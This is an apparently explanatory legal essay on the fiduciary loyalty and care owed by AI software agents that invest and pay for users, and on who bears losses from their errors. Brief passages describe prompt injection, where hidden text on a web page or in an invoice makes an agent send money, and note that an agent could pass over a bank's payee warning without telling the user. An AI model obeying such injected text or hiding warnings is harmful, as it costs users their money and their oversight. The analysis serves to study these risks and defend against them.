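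The Commission approved the proposal for public comment by three votes to two. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda criticised it as too broad, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry*. They had a point, because the definition of covered technology included any algorithm, model "or similar method or process" that predicts or guides investment behaviour or outcomes, which could cover a simple spreadsheet. A conflict existed whenever the technology took any interest of the firm into account. Firms would have had to act only on conflicts that put them ahead of investors, but they would have had to examine a lot of harmless software to find them.

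The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with its 2023 plan to redefine custody. It wrote in its 2025 notice of the same title that it did not intend to issue a final rule and would have to issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025) notes that most observers had already doubted that the new Commission would adopt the withdrawn proposals. Advisers remain fiduciaries, and under a separate 2019 rule brokers must still disclose, mitigate or eliminate conflicts when they recommend investments to ordinary customers. A narrower proposal covering only software that makes or recommends trades would have kept the useful requirement to test for bias.

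### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sets a similar but stricter test for AI assistants in general. A company with a conflict must eliminate it if possible, and otherwise prevent it from affecting its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Lange, a philosopher, derives this test from fiduciary doctrine but presents it as a standard for how companies should organise themselves, not as a claim users could bring in court. He applies it to whichever company controls the relevant decisions, so it could cover a provider or a developer.

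A provider that receives commissions could eliminate the conflict by refusing them or passing them on to users. It could neutralise the conflict by charging every seller the same fee or by withholding commission data from the model. A provider that could not stop its program from favouring the provider's own token would have to stop letting the program choose tokens.

Lange's most controversial claim is that optimising an assistant for engagement is itself a conflict of interest. He distinguishes three kinds of measurement:

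- Signals that track whether the user benefits create no conflict.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute. Relying on them is at first a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the company leaves a known flaw uncorrected because correcting it would reduce engagement.
- Measures of engagement that are tied to retention or revenue create a true conflict, because the company is then shaping the assistant's behaviour around its own interest.

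In Lange's view, the breach does not depend on harm. He compares it to the breach of a trustee who puts trust money into a venture she personally profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, as Boardman was. Correcting the assistant's answers is not enough, because the company would make its next decision under the same conflict.

Companies can try to neutralise the conflict by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant, recording the reasons for decisions, making someone accountable for them, and letting outsiders review the training. But Lange thinks the conflict is harder to neutralise in an AI than in a human financial adviser, whose commission is separate from her advice. If a company trains a model on a target that includes revenue, the preference for profitable answers becomes part of the model. Hiding the commission data would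 then not help much, because the model could have learned which sellers are profitable without seeing a commission.

The argument is persuasive for a provider whose revenue rises with every trade or purchase. It is weaker for one that charges a flat subscription, since users of a program that handles money may renew mainly because it saves them money. Retention is then a fairly good measure of benefit, though a provider could still raise it dishonestly, for example by making the program understate its losses. Lange does not forbid commercial motives altogether, and his test depends on a difference between what keeps users engaged and what benefits them. He thinks this difference is frequent, but how often it occurs with software that spends or invests is an empirical question.

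### Whether strict loyalty would ban useful businesses

One objection to strict loyalty is that it would rule out products people want, especially free ones. Suppose one shopping program costs 10 dollars a month, and another is free but takes commissions that add 25 dollars to each large purchase. Someone who makes two large purchases a year pays 120 dollars for the first program and 50 for the second. A rule that banned commissions would make this user worse off.

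Traditional fiduciary law lets the provider of the free program keep its commissions if the user consents after a proper explanation and the provider deals fairly. A user who makes 20 large purchases a year would pay 500 dollars in commissions, so the explanation should include the likely annual cost. Software can provide this figure more easily than a human broker because it can calculate it from the user's own purchases.

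Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) is closer to this position than to Lange's. He would require a company to disclose a conflict, eliminate it or refuse the service. If a user asks for advice on small-business loans, for example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to reveal that funding. The company could still pursue engagement as long as it put the user's interests first. Erickson answers the objection that this is impractical by noting that law firms and medical practices operate under fiduciary duties. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because clients or insurers usually pay those firms and practices directly, whereas a free program has to get its money from someone other than the user.

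Consent also protects people less when they delegate to software to avoid being asked. A user who gets 50 conflict notices a week will stop reading them. Lange makes a similar point about assistants that flatter their users, since people forget a warning they saw at sign-up or assume it does not apply to the current conversation. Senator Warner's bill would not let users waive its duties. That would protect inattentive users but could deprive the occasional shopper of the cheaper program.

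Since 2006, US pension law has let firms that advise members of workplace retirement plans accept certain fees that would otherwise be illegal. Either the advice must come from a computer model that an independent expert has certified as unbiased, or the firm's fees must not vary with the investments the member chooses. An auditor must check compliance every year. This compromise neutralises the conflict of interest without banning the business or relying on members to read disclosures. Certification would be harder for a language model. An expert can inspect a fixed formula much more easily than a model that may answer the same question differently the next day, and a provider that switches models every few months might need a new certificate each time.

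## Care: errors in trading code and the prudent use of models

A provider with no conflict of interest can still lose a user's money through carelessness. The duty of care covers such losses, but it does not require a fiduciary to guarantee a good result. The best-known disputes about automated investing all ended in settlements, so the law on careless software comes mostly from what regulators alleged and what companies agreed to pay.

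### The prudent investor rule

The main US rule for trustees is in the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that most states have adopted in some form. A trustee must invest as a prudent investor would, with reasonable care, skill and caution, in light of the trust's purposes. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that this is a higher standard than that of the reasonable person in ordinary negligence law, because it assumes expertise in investing. Trustees who have special skills, or who got the job by claiming to have them, must use them.

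Under the Act, a court judges a decision by the facts at the time. A trustee who buys a bank's shares after checking its accounts is not in breach if the bank later collapses because of a well-hidden fraud. The court also looks at the whole portfolio, so a speculative share might be reasonable as 2% of a trust's assets but reckless as 100%. Trustees must diversify unless special circumstances make the trust better off without diversification.

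Most providers are not trustees, so the Act does not apply to them. But a provider that counts as an investment adviser has a similar duty. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, the adviser must make a reasonable inquiry into a client's objectives and reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest.

### Delegation or use of a tool

The Act lets trustees delegate investment decisions to another person, but they must take care in selecting that person, setting the terms, and periodically reviewing the person's work. A trustee who does this is not liable for the other person's decisions. That person owes the trust a duty of care, so the beneficiaries can sue them instead.

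Suppose an uncle holds 10,000 dollars on trust for a child's schooling and lets a software agent invest it. If the law treated this as delegation to the program, a careful uncle would not be liable for the program's bad decisions, and the child would have only a worthless claim against the program. Treating the program as the uncle's tool, as Solum and DeMott would, avoids this result.

The uncle's liability depends on whether he has delegated to a company. If he hires a provider that runs the program and manages the money, he has delegated to the provider, and the program is the provider's tool. The child can claim against the provider for careless investment, and against the uncle only if he chose, instructed or monitored the provider carelessly. If the uncle downloads an open-source program and runs it at home, he has probably delegated to no one. The program's choices are then his own,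 and he has to defend them by the standard of a prudent investor.

Much like the uncle at home, a provider that licenses its model from a developer has bought a tool, and its customers can still hold it to account. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) makes this point about investment managers that use a third party's system. It also says a court is unlikely, in the short term, to accept the argument that an AI system's independent decisions break the chain of causation between the manager and the loss.

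Calling the program a tool identifies who is liable, but it does not ensure that anyone is supervising it. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) describes a human adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed accounts. Looking at each account for one minute would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The law firm concludes that the adviser can exercise effectively no judgment over any particular decision. A court would do better to examine the automatic checks of a provider in that position, and should give it no credit for having a human in charge.

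Pinchas Huberman, a legal scholar, would go further and treat autonomous machines as legal agents without legal personhood. Whoever deploys the machine would be liable for the harm it wrongfully causes, much as an employer is liable for an employee. Unlike under the tool approach, a provider could not escape liability by proving that it had chosen and supervised the program well. But courts would need a standard for deciding when a machine has acted wrongfully.

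### AXA Rosenberg's coding error

AXA Rosenberg was a group of investment firms in California that let a computer model choose shares largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) explains what went wrong. One part of the model estimated companies' future earnings, another estimated risk, and a third, the Optimizer, weighed the two and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the group introduced a new version of the risk part, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the Optimizer.

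Some parts of the risk component reported figures as percentages and others as decimals. The Optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals but did not. It could therefore receive a 5% risk as 0.05 instead of 5 and treat it as a hundredth of its real size. The error affected risks that many shares have in common, such as exposure to one industry or country. No independent reviewer checked the programmers' work, and the group's simulations before launch did not reveal the error.

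An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the model with its planned replacement, and proposed fixing it immediately. A senior official told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and not fix it until the replacement was ready. He specifically said not to tell the group's chief investment officer. Clients were already complaining that their portfolios were too concentrated in certain industries. In July the group told one of them that market volatility was to blame.

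Staff fixed the error between September and November 2009 but did not tell some members of the committee that approved the change what it was for. In October a director asked about the model's poor results, and the official replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. An employee told the chief executive about the error in late November. The group disclosed it to the SEC at the end of March 2010, on the day examiners arrived at its offices, and to clients two weeks later.

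The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. An outside firm calculated the loss by estimating, month by month, how much extra risk each account had carried and how that had affected its returns. The group repaid the whole sum and paid a $25 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Barr Rosenberg created the model and was apparently the senior official. The SEC announced that he later agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the securities industry. It took no action against another senior executive, who had cooperated.

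Investors also sued, and Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reported a settlement that still needed court approval. By then the group's assets under management had fallen from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion, partly because clients left over the error.

### Two Sigma's unrepaired weakness

Two Sigma is a large New York investment firm that also relies on computer models. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced settled charges that it had breached its fiduciary duties by failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in those models. Employees knew by March 2019 that the people who built the models could change them without approval, but the firm did not deal with the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for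 clients that it would not otherwise have made.

Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The penalties were more than half of the repayment, compared with about a ninth for AXA Rosenberg. But the two cases are hard to compare, because Two Sigma also settled a separate charge of violating the SEC's whistleblower protection rule.

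The employee was apparently Jian Wu, whom the SEC sued in September 2025. According to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025), the SEC alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 to collect millions of dollars in pay. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reports that prosecutors also charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The indictment alleges that after the firm discovered the scheme, Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

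Two Sigma was therefore arguably a victim too, but this did not excuse it, because it had known for years that someone could do what Wu allegedly did. A provider of software agents can easily have the same weakness. If any of its engineers can edit the system prompt without review, one of them could add a sentence that changes how the program invests every user's money.

### *Tyndaris v VWM*

The main English dispute began with a sales pitch in March 2017. Over lunch in Dubai, Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris, an investment manager, told Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong businessman, about a fund that would run entirely on AI. According to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*, a supercomputer called K1 would scan news and social media, estimate investors' mood, and trade US stock futures on its predictions. Costa sent Li simulations with double-digit returns.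 Li's company, VWM, wanted no human intervention in the trading, to remove emotion and bias.

K1 started trading in December 2017 and eventually managed $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was Li's own money and the rest was borrowed from Citigroup. It lost about $22 million overall, which was less than 1% of the money it managed but nearly 9% of Li's own stake. About $20 million of that loss came on 14 February 2018 from a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Li's lawyers argued that a system as sophisticated as Costa had described would not have triggered the order.

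VWM told Tyndaris to stop trading. Tyndaris then sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The court would also have had to decide how well Tyndaris had tested K1, how much human intervention was appropriate, and whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager. But the parties settled in May 2020, before trial, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so no judge answered these questions.

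An answer to the question about human intervention would have been the most useful to users of software agents. A client who asks for a system with no human involvement can hardly complain that nobody reviewed each trade. But a prudent manager should still have tested the system thoroughly and been ready to switch it off, because a client who wants trading without emotion has not agreed to give up those safeguards.

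### Whether an error is enough for liability

None of these disputes rested on a programming mistake alone. The SEC found that AXA Rosenberg's advisers breached their fiduciary duty by concealing the error and delaying its repair. Two Sigma left a known weakness unaddressed. VWM complained that Tyndaris had misdescribed its product, and the SEC complained that Schwab had misdescribed its cash holdings.

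Advisers can be liable even for honest errors. The SEC separately faulted AXA Rosenberg for weak quality control before the launch in 2007, when nobody knew of any error. This violated a rule that requires advisers to have adequate compliance procedures, and would have done so even if the group had disclosed the error on the day it found it. The SEC also did not have to prove that the group intended to deceive investors, because negligence is enough under the provisions of the Securities Act that it used. The group repaid losses from the entire period of the error, including the two years before anyone discovered it.

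A firm that finds an error, fixes it the same week and repays its clients is much less likely to become the subject of an SEC order. The published cases therefore overrepresent firms that responded badly to their errors, and are a poor guide to what a firm that responded well would owe.

A small Canadian case comes closer to imposing liability for the error itself. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and ordered it to pay the difference in fare. Nobody had hidden anything, and the correct policy was one click away. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. However, the case concerned a false statement about the airline's own rules, which is much easier to identify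 as an error than a bad investment.

### What standard to apply to software that learns

AXA Rosenberg's model contained a mistake that a programmer could find and correct, but a language model that makes a foolish investment may have no such mistake. In that case, a court would need another way to decide whether the provider was careless.

The most familiar option is to compare the program's decision with what a prudent human professional would have done. Courts have long applied this standard, users can understand it, and a provider cannot lower it by replacing people with software. But software and people are good at different things. A program can check 3,000 share prices every minute, so it seems too lenient to excuse an oversight because a human would have missed the same thing. A program can also make errors that no professional would make, and human practice offers little guidance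 on how to judge them.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses a version of this standard that would be higher for software built for a particular field, such as investing, than for a general-purpose program doing the same work. The paper raises the concern that large developers would avoid liability by not building specialised products, leaving that market to smaller companies whose products are less reliable. A court could reduce this problem by basing the standard on what the provider lets the program do. A general-purpose assistant that its provider connects to brokerage accounts should have to invest as carefully as a product called an investment assistant.

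A stricter option is to require the program to perform as well as the best system available. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) provides some precedent for holding an industry to a higher standard than its own. A US appeal court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

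But radios were cheap and clearly useful, whereas only one model can be the best, and the best one may change every few weeks. A duty to use the best model would put every other provider in breach until it switched. Switching is also risky, since an upgrade introduced AXA Rosenberg's error. If every provider used the same model, their programs might all sell the same shares at once. A weaker duty seems workable, requiring a provider to compare its system regularly with reasonable alternatives and to have a good reason for keeping one that does clearly worse.

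Much of the law makes liability depend on what someone intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that present AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so companies might escape liability by using them. They would hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs to objective standards of conduct, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind. In copyright, for example, they would ask whether the company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of litigating over each output.

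Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, dispute the premise. As the law firm Jones Walker summarises their argument, courts have always inferred intention from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, so they could do the same with AI. This matters for fraud and for cases like *Quoine*, where the result depended on what a programmer knew, but less for the duty of care, which has always been largely objective. For that duty, the more serious problem with Ayres and Balkin's proposal is that "sufficient efforts" is vague, so a provider cannot know in advance how much testing is enough.

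*Acting with AI* (2026) tries to supply the missing detail with a "Reasonable Agent Standard". One of the paper's motivating cases is a personal software agent that allegedly committed its user to a large sponsorship payment. A developer would meet the standard by building in certain features, including "constraint verification gates", which check a planned action against the user's limits. Users could waive some of these protections, but only through a specific and informed choice in proportion to the risk. One advantage of the standard is that an auditor can verify that the features exist. However, the features would not have caught AXA Rosenberg's error, because every trade could have passed a check that relied on the same wrong figures. Developers might also add the required features and test little else.

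Insurers may settle some of this before courts do. Simmons & Simmons expects them to demand minimum standards of testing and reliability as a condition of cover.

### All 10,000 dollars in one share

Suppose a user gives a provider's software agent $10,000, their only savings, with the instruction "make this grow". The agent puts it all into shares of one small biotechnology company awaiting the results of a drug trial. Six months later, the shares' price has either halved or doubled, while a sensible mix of funds would have gained 3%.

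If the provider is a fiduciary, it has probably breached its duty of care in both cases, because it made the same decision in each before the trial results were known. The instruction "Make this grow" does not excuse the provider. Riedl and Desai explain that in agency law, implied authority fills the gaps in an incomplete instruction. This one reasonably implies taking some risk, but not staking everything on one drug. A prudent adviser would have asked when the user needed the money and how much they could afford to lose.

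The answer could change if the user had another 490,000 dollars in index funds. The biotechnology shares would then be 2% of the user's savings, and a prudent adviser might well have bought them. Failing to check the user's other accounts is hard to justify when the program can read their balances.

The damages the user can recover do depend on the share price. If the shares halve, the user has 5,000 dollars instead of 10,300, so the damages would be about 5,300. If they double, the user has 20,000 dollars and no loss to claim for. Under the duty of loyalty, by contrast, a fiduciary may have to hand over a profit even if the user came out ahead. The SEC could still act if the shares double, since it does not have to prove that a client lost money.

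The provider cannot use one user's gain to pay for another's loss. If its program makes similar bets for 1,000 users and 500 users double their money, the provider still owes the other 500 about $2.65 million. Damages can therefore deter reckless investing even when it is profitable on average.

The choice of standard matters more if the program rarely behaves this way. Suppose the provider tested the same instruction 1,000 times, and the program put everything into one share in two of the tests. By the standard of a prudent professional, the decision is still indefensible, and the user whose shares halved should be compensated. If the standard is whether the provider made sufficient efforts, the provider could argue that it had tested carefully and reduced the risk to 0.2%, and the user might get nothing. That argument seems weak here, because a simple limit on how much goes into any one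 share would have prevented the purchase. It would be stronger if no cheap safeguard could have prevented the failure.

People also disagree about whose attitude to risk the program should have. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) contrasts two ideas of care. Under the first, the program should accurately predict what the user would do, so buying the shares might be acceptable for a user who likes to gamble. Under the second, exposing someone to an unreasonable chance of loss is itself a harm, so the program wronged the user even if the shares doubled. Under fiduciary law, clients may choose to take large risks, but the adviser is expected to find out that they want to, and three words are poor evidence of that.

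A user who sees that the account has grown to 20,000 dollars, understands that it is all in one company and tells the program to keep it there would have difficulty blaming the provider for a later fall. Notifying the user only that the balance has doubled would not shift the risk to them.

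## Who bears the loss when a software agent pays wrongly or is deceived

When a payment goes wrong, the user's right to a refund depends mostly on the payment method and who authorised the payment, not on whether the provider was loyal or careful. A bank may therefore have to refund a user even if the provider did nothing wrong. If the provider was reckless, the bank may still owe the user nothing, but the user can sue the provider for breach of a duty of care.

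### Unauthorised transfers under US law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic payments from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes the definition of an unauthorised transfer, which requires that someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and that the consumer received no benefit from it.

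The user's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly they report it:

- A user who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss bears at most $50.
- A user who reports it later bears at most $500.
- A user who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it has no limit on later losses that a report would have prevented.

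If nobody lost or stole a card or password, the first two limits do not apply, and a user who reports within the 60 days bears none of the loss. Carelessness does not raise the limits, even if the user wrote their PIN on the card. In court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers made by someone to whom the consumer "furnished" the card, password or other access device, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. The exclusion applies even if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given, according to *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation E. A father who lends his daughter a debit card for $50 of groceries therefore cannot make the bank refund the $500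 she spends on concert tickets.

### Whether giving software a password triggers the exclusion

The regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, defines a person as "a natural person or an organization". Software is neither, so a user could argue that giving a password to a program is not furnishing it to a person and that the exclusion does not apply.

This argument has a serious flaw, because the main definition also requires a person other than the consumer to have initiated the transfer. If the program is merely the user's tool, the user loses because they initiated the transfer, so it was not unauthorised. If the provider initiated it by running the program on its servers, the user still loses, because the provider is an organisation to which the user gave the password and the exclusion applies.

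The user has a better argument if a thief deceived the software. The thief is a person, had no authority, and arguably initiated the transfer through the software. According to Memcyco, a fraud-prevention company, CFPB guidance also treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the password by fraud, for example by impersonating the bank on the phone. The bank can reply that this thief never had the password and only deceived a program that was allowed to use it. Banks generally treat a transfer as authorised when a scammer persuades the customer to send the money, and persuading the customer's software looks similar.

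Which comparison is better seems to depend on what the thief did. If hidden text on a web page makes the software send money that the user never asked it to send (prompt injection), the thief has in effect taken control of the program, which is closer to stealing a card. If the page advertises a camera that does not exist and the software buys it on an errand the user gave it, the software has made a mistake that a human shopper could also make.

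A law firm's alert on Mondaq calls it "largely settled" that users who hand over credentials are responsible for what follows, whether the recipient is human or AI. But in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, wrote only that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. Banks would benefit if consumers were clearly liable, so the association's caution suggests that the question is still open.

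Regulators have not settled who bears these losses. The association reported in January 2026 that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by software agents. By October, officials thought the law might need clarifying, according to Albu. In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would add "fraudulently induced" transfers to the statute. It would help many people whom scammers deceive directly, but a court would still have to decide whether deceiving someone's software counts.

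A user might also have rights against the provider under the same regulation. The regulation applies to companies that hold a consumer's account "directly or indirectly", as CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains, and to companies that issue an access device and agree to provide transfer services. A provider that keeps a user's dollars in a hosted wallet could therefore have to investigate and correct errors as a bank does. The older commentary in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205* relieves consumers of liability for erroneous transfers by an institution's employee. A program is not an employee, but it would be odd if a company could avoid this liability by replacing its staff with software.

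### $2,000 paid to a fake shop

Suppose a user tells a software agent to buy a particular camera for up to $2,000. The agent finds a convincing but fraudulent web page and pays the full amount. No camera arrives, and nobody can find the thief.

If the agent paid by bank transfer in the US, the user probably recovers nothing from the bank, because they authorised the agent to buy a camera. A debit card is safer. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major card networks voluntarily give cardholders more protection than federal law requires, including extra rights to a chargeback, which reverses a payment through the network. Those rights normally cover goods that never arrive, so a user who paid by debit card would probably get the $2,000 back.

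With a **credit card**, the user has a statutory right to a refund. The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a use is authorised if the person who made it had even apparent authority, which is harder for the user to dispute than actual authority. The user does not need to dispute authority if the seller did not deliver the goods as agreed, because that counts as a billing error regardless of who or what chose the shop. The user has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge.

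**Wire transfers** generally come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, not Regulation E. The bank and the customer agree on a security procedure, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can usually treat the order as the customer's, even if the customer did not authorise it. The customer can escape liability by proving that the order came neither from someone they had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source they controlled. This exception is of little use to users whose own software sent the wire, so they would recover nothing from the bank.

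The UK has separate refund rules for unauthorised payments and for payments that victims were tricked into authorising, and a payment by a deceived software agent may qualify under neither. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the London think tank RUSI, gives the example of a small business that lets software pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that changes the bank details, and the software pays it. The bank can argue that the payment was authorised, since customers can consent in advance. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse victims tricked into authorising a bank transfer. But that scheme applies when fraudsters "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and its rules do not specify whether deceiving a consumer's software is enough.

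Deceiving the agent should be enough for a claim, because the victim, the fraud and the loss are the same as if the fraudster had deceived the owner. A bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim, so the camera buyer would recover most of the money. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's main financial regulator, is planning a framework that covers delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

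EU banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or password, and all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. A bank would probably treat the camera payment as authorised and refuse a refund. If a company licensed to initiate payments from customers' bank accounts initiates an unauthorised one, the bank refunds the customer first and can then claim the money from the company if the company was responsible. A provider with this licence could therefore have to pay for its own failures without the user having to sue it.

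EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on revised rules under which banks would have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. The refund requirement would not cover a customer deceived by a fake camera shop. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer before the transfer if it does not. The warning may not protect someone who uses a software agent, because the agent could receive it and continue without telling the user.

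A blockchain has no rule for reversing payments. If a company holds the key, the user might try to rely on Regulation E, but whether that regulation covers digital assets is unsettled. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed interpreting it to cover some of them, including stablecoins, but withdrew the proposal that May. A stablecoin's issuer can sometimes freeze stolen tokens, but only before the thief exchanges them.

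| How the agent paid the fake shop | What the user probably recovers | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| US bank transfer | Nothing | Nobody |
| US debit card | $2,000 | The bank, under the card network's rules |
| US credit card | $2,000 | The card issuer |
| US wire | Nothing | Nobody |
| UK bank transfer | All but £100, if the fraud scheme covers deceived software | The user's bank, which shares the cost with the thief's bank |
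| EU bank transfer | Nothing | Nobody |
| Blockchain | Nothing, unless an issuer freezes the tokens in time | The thief's frozen tokens |

In each case the user may also have a claim against the provider for carelessness, for example if its program never checked whether the shop was genuine.

The Consumer Bankers Association worries that software agents looking for lower prices will choose payment systems with fewer protections. Suppose a shop offers 2% off a $2,000 camera for payment in stablecoins. The user saves $40 but gives up the right to recover the money if the purchase goes wrong. That is a bad bargain if more than one such purchase in 50 goes wrong, but an agent that only compares prices would always accept the discount.

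### An honest mistake about the amount

Now suppose the user asks the software agent to pay an electrician's $200 bill, and it pays $2,000. No one has been dishonest.

Under Regulation E, the errors a bank must correct include an "incorrect" transfer. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, warns that banks might unwittingly be underwriting the risk that software agents get transactions wrong. The bank seems unlikely to bear the loss in this case, because it sent exactly the amount it was told to. The commentary about family members who exceed their authority also suggests that the user bears the loss.

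Banks have a practical reason to resist such claims. They may see what a software agent spent but not what the customer authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference. Unless the payment includes a record of the customer's limit, a bank cannot easily tell whether the agent made an error or the customer regrets the purchase.

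The user's best claim is against the electrician, who normally has to return the $1,800 because nobody owed it. This claim does not depend on the payment method, so a user who overpays on a blockchain and knows who received the money has a better chance of recovering it than a victim of fraud. The electrician may have a defence if they spent the money in good faith before learning of the mistake. The UK fraud scheme does not apply because there was no fraud.

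The result is different if the software ordered ten $200 lamps instead of one. That order probably created a binding contract, so the shop can keep the money unless its returns policy or consumer law lets the user send the lamps back. The user would then have to claim any loss from the provider.

### The bot that gave away its tokens

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's token. According to ForkLog, the bot's task was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers created a token named after the bot and gave the bot 5% of the supply. A user on the social network X then asked the bot for 4 SOL, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the bot sent its entire holding of the Lobstar Wilde token.

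Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000, worth roughly $250,000. The OECD incident database entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000. Both figures overstate what the tokens could have raised, since the recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 for those he could sell in a market with few buyers.

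The cause is less certain. The bot later wrote that it had meant to send $4, but 52,439 tokens were worth about $250 at the price used for the $250,000 estimate. HODL FM reports that Pash gave no detailed explanation and that some people suspected a publicity stunt, though this is unconfirmed.

There is no sign that anyone reversed the transfer, and no bank or card network was involved that could have reversed it. Pash's only real recourse was against the recipient. Courts can order someone to return a gift made by serious mistake, and a person who asks for 4 SOL and receives 5% of a token's supply can hardly have thought the amount was intended. But Pash would have had to identify him and then show whose mistake it was, since the bot had chosen the amount. The recipient could also have argued that someone who lets a bot give away tokens unsupervised accepts this risk. A wallet rule limiting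 each transfer to $500 would have prevented almost all of the loss, whatever the cause.

### Terms that put all the risk on the user

In November 2026, several large US banks rewrote their terms to make customers responsible for software agents. Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that requests from outside AI tools "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself has stronger wording, under which an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). The bank does not monitor what agents do, even if someone has manipulated them, and customers must keep evidence that they revoked an agent's access.

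Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for human delegates. The May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treats anything a customer's delegate does as authorised, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend".

Citi went further by making customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. A month earlier, Citi had said that it did not allow outside agents to log in, so the term mainly affects customers who let them in anyway. Robinhood's disclaimer similarly makes users assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

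The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits these terms, because consumers cannot waive their rights under it by contract. A bank cannot "deem" a transfer authorised if it is unauthorised under the statute. Suppose a hacker steals a user's bank password from the provider's servers and takes $2,000. The hacker has no authority, and the user did not furnish the password to the hacker, so Citi's term should fail if the account is a consumer's. Wells Fargo acknowledges this limit in its agreement by making the liability provisions "subject to applicable law or regulation".

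If the software agent makes a mistake, the exclusion in Regulation E probably already puts the loss on the user, so the bank's terms add little. Those terms matter most where the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not apply, as with business accounts and most wires and securities trades. A small company whose software pays a forged invoice has much weaker protection than its owner would have with a personal account.

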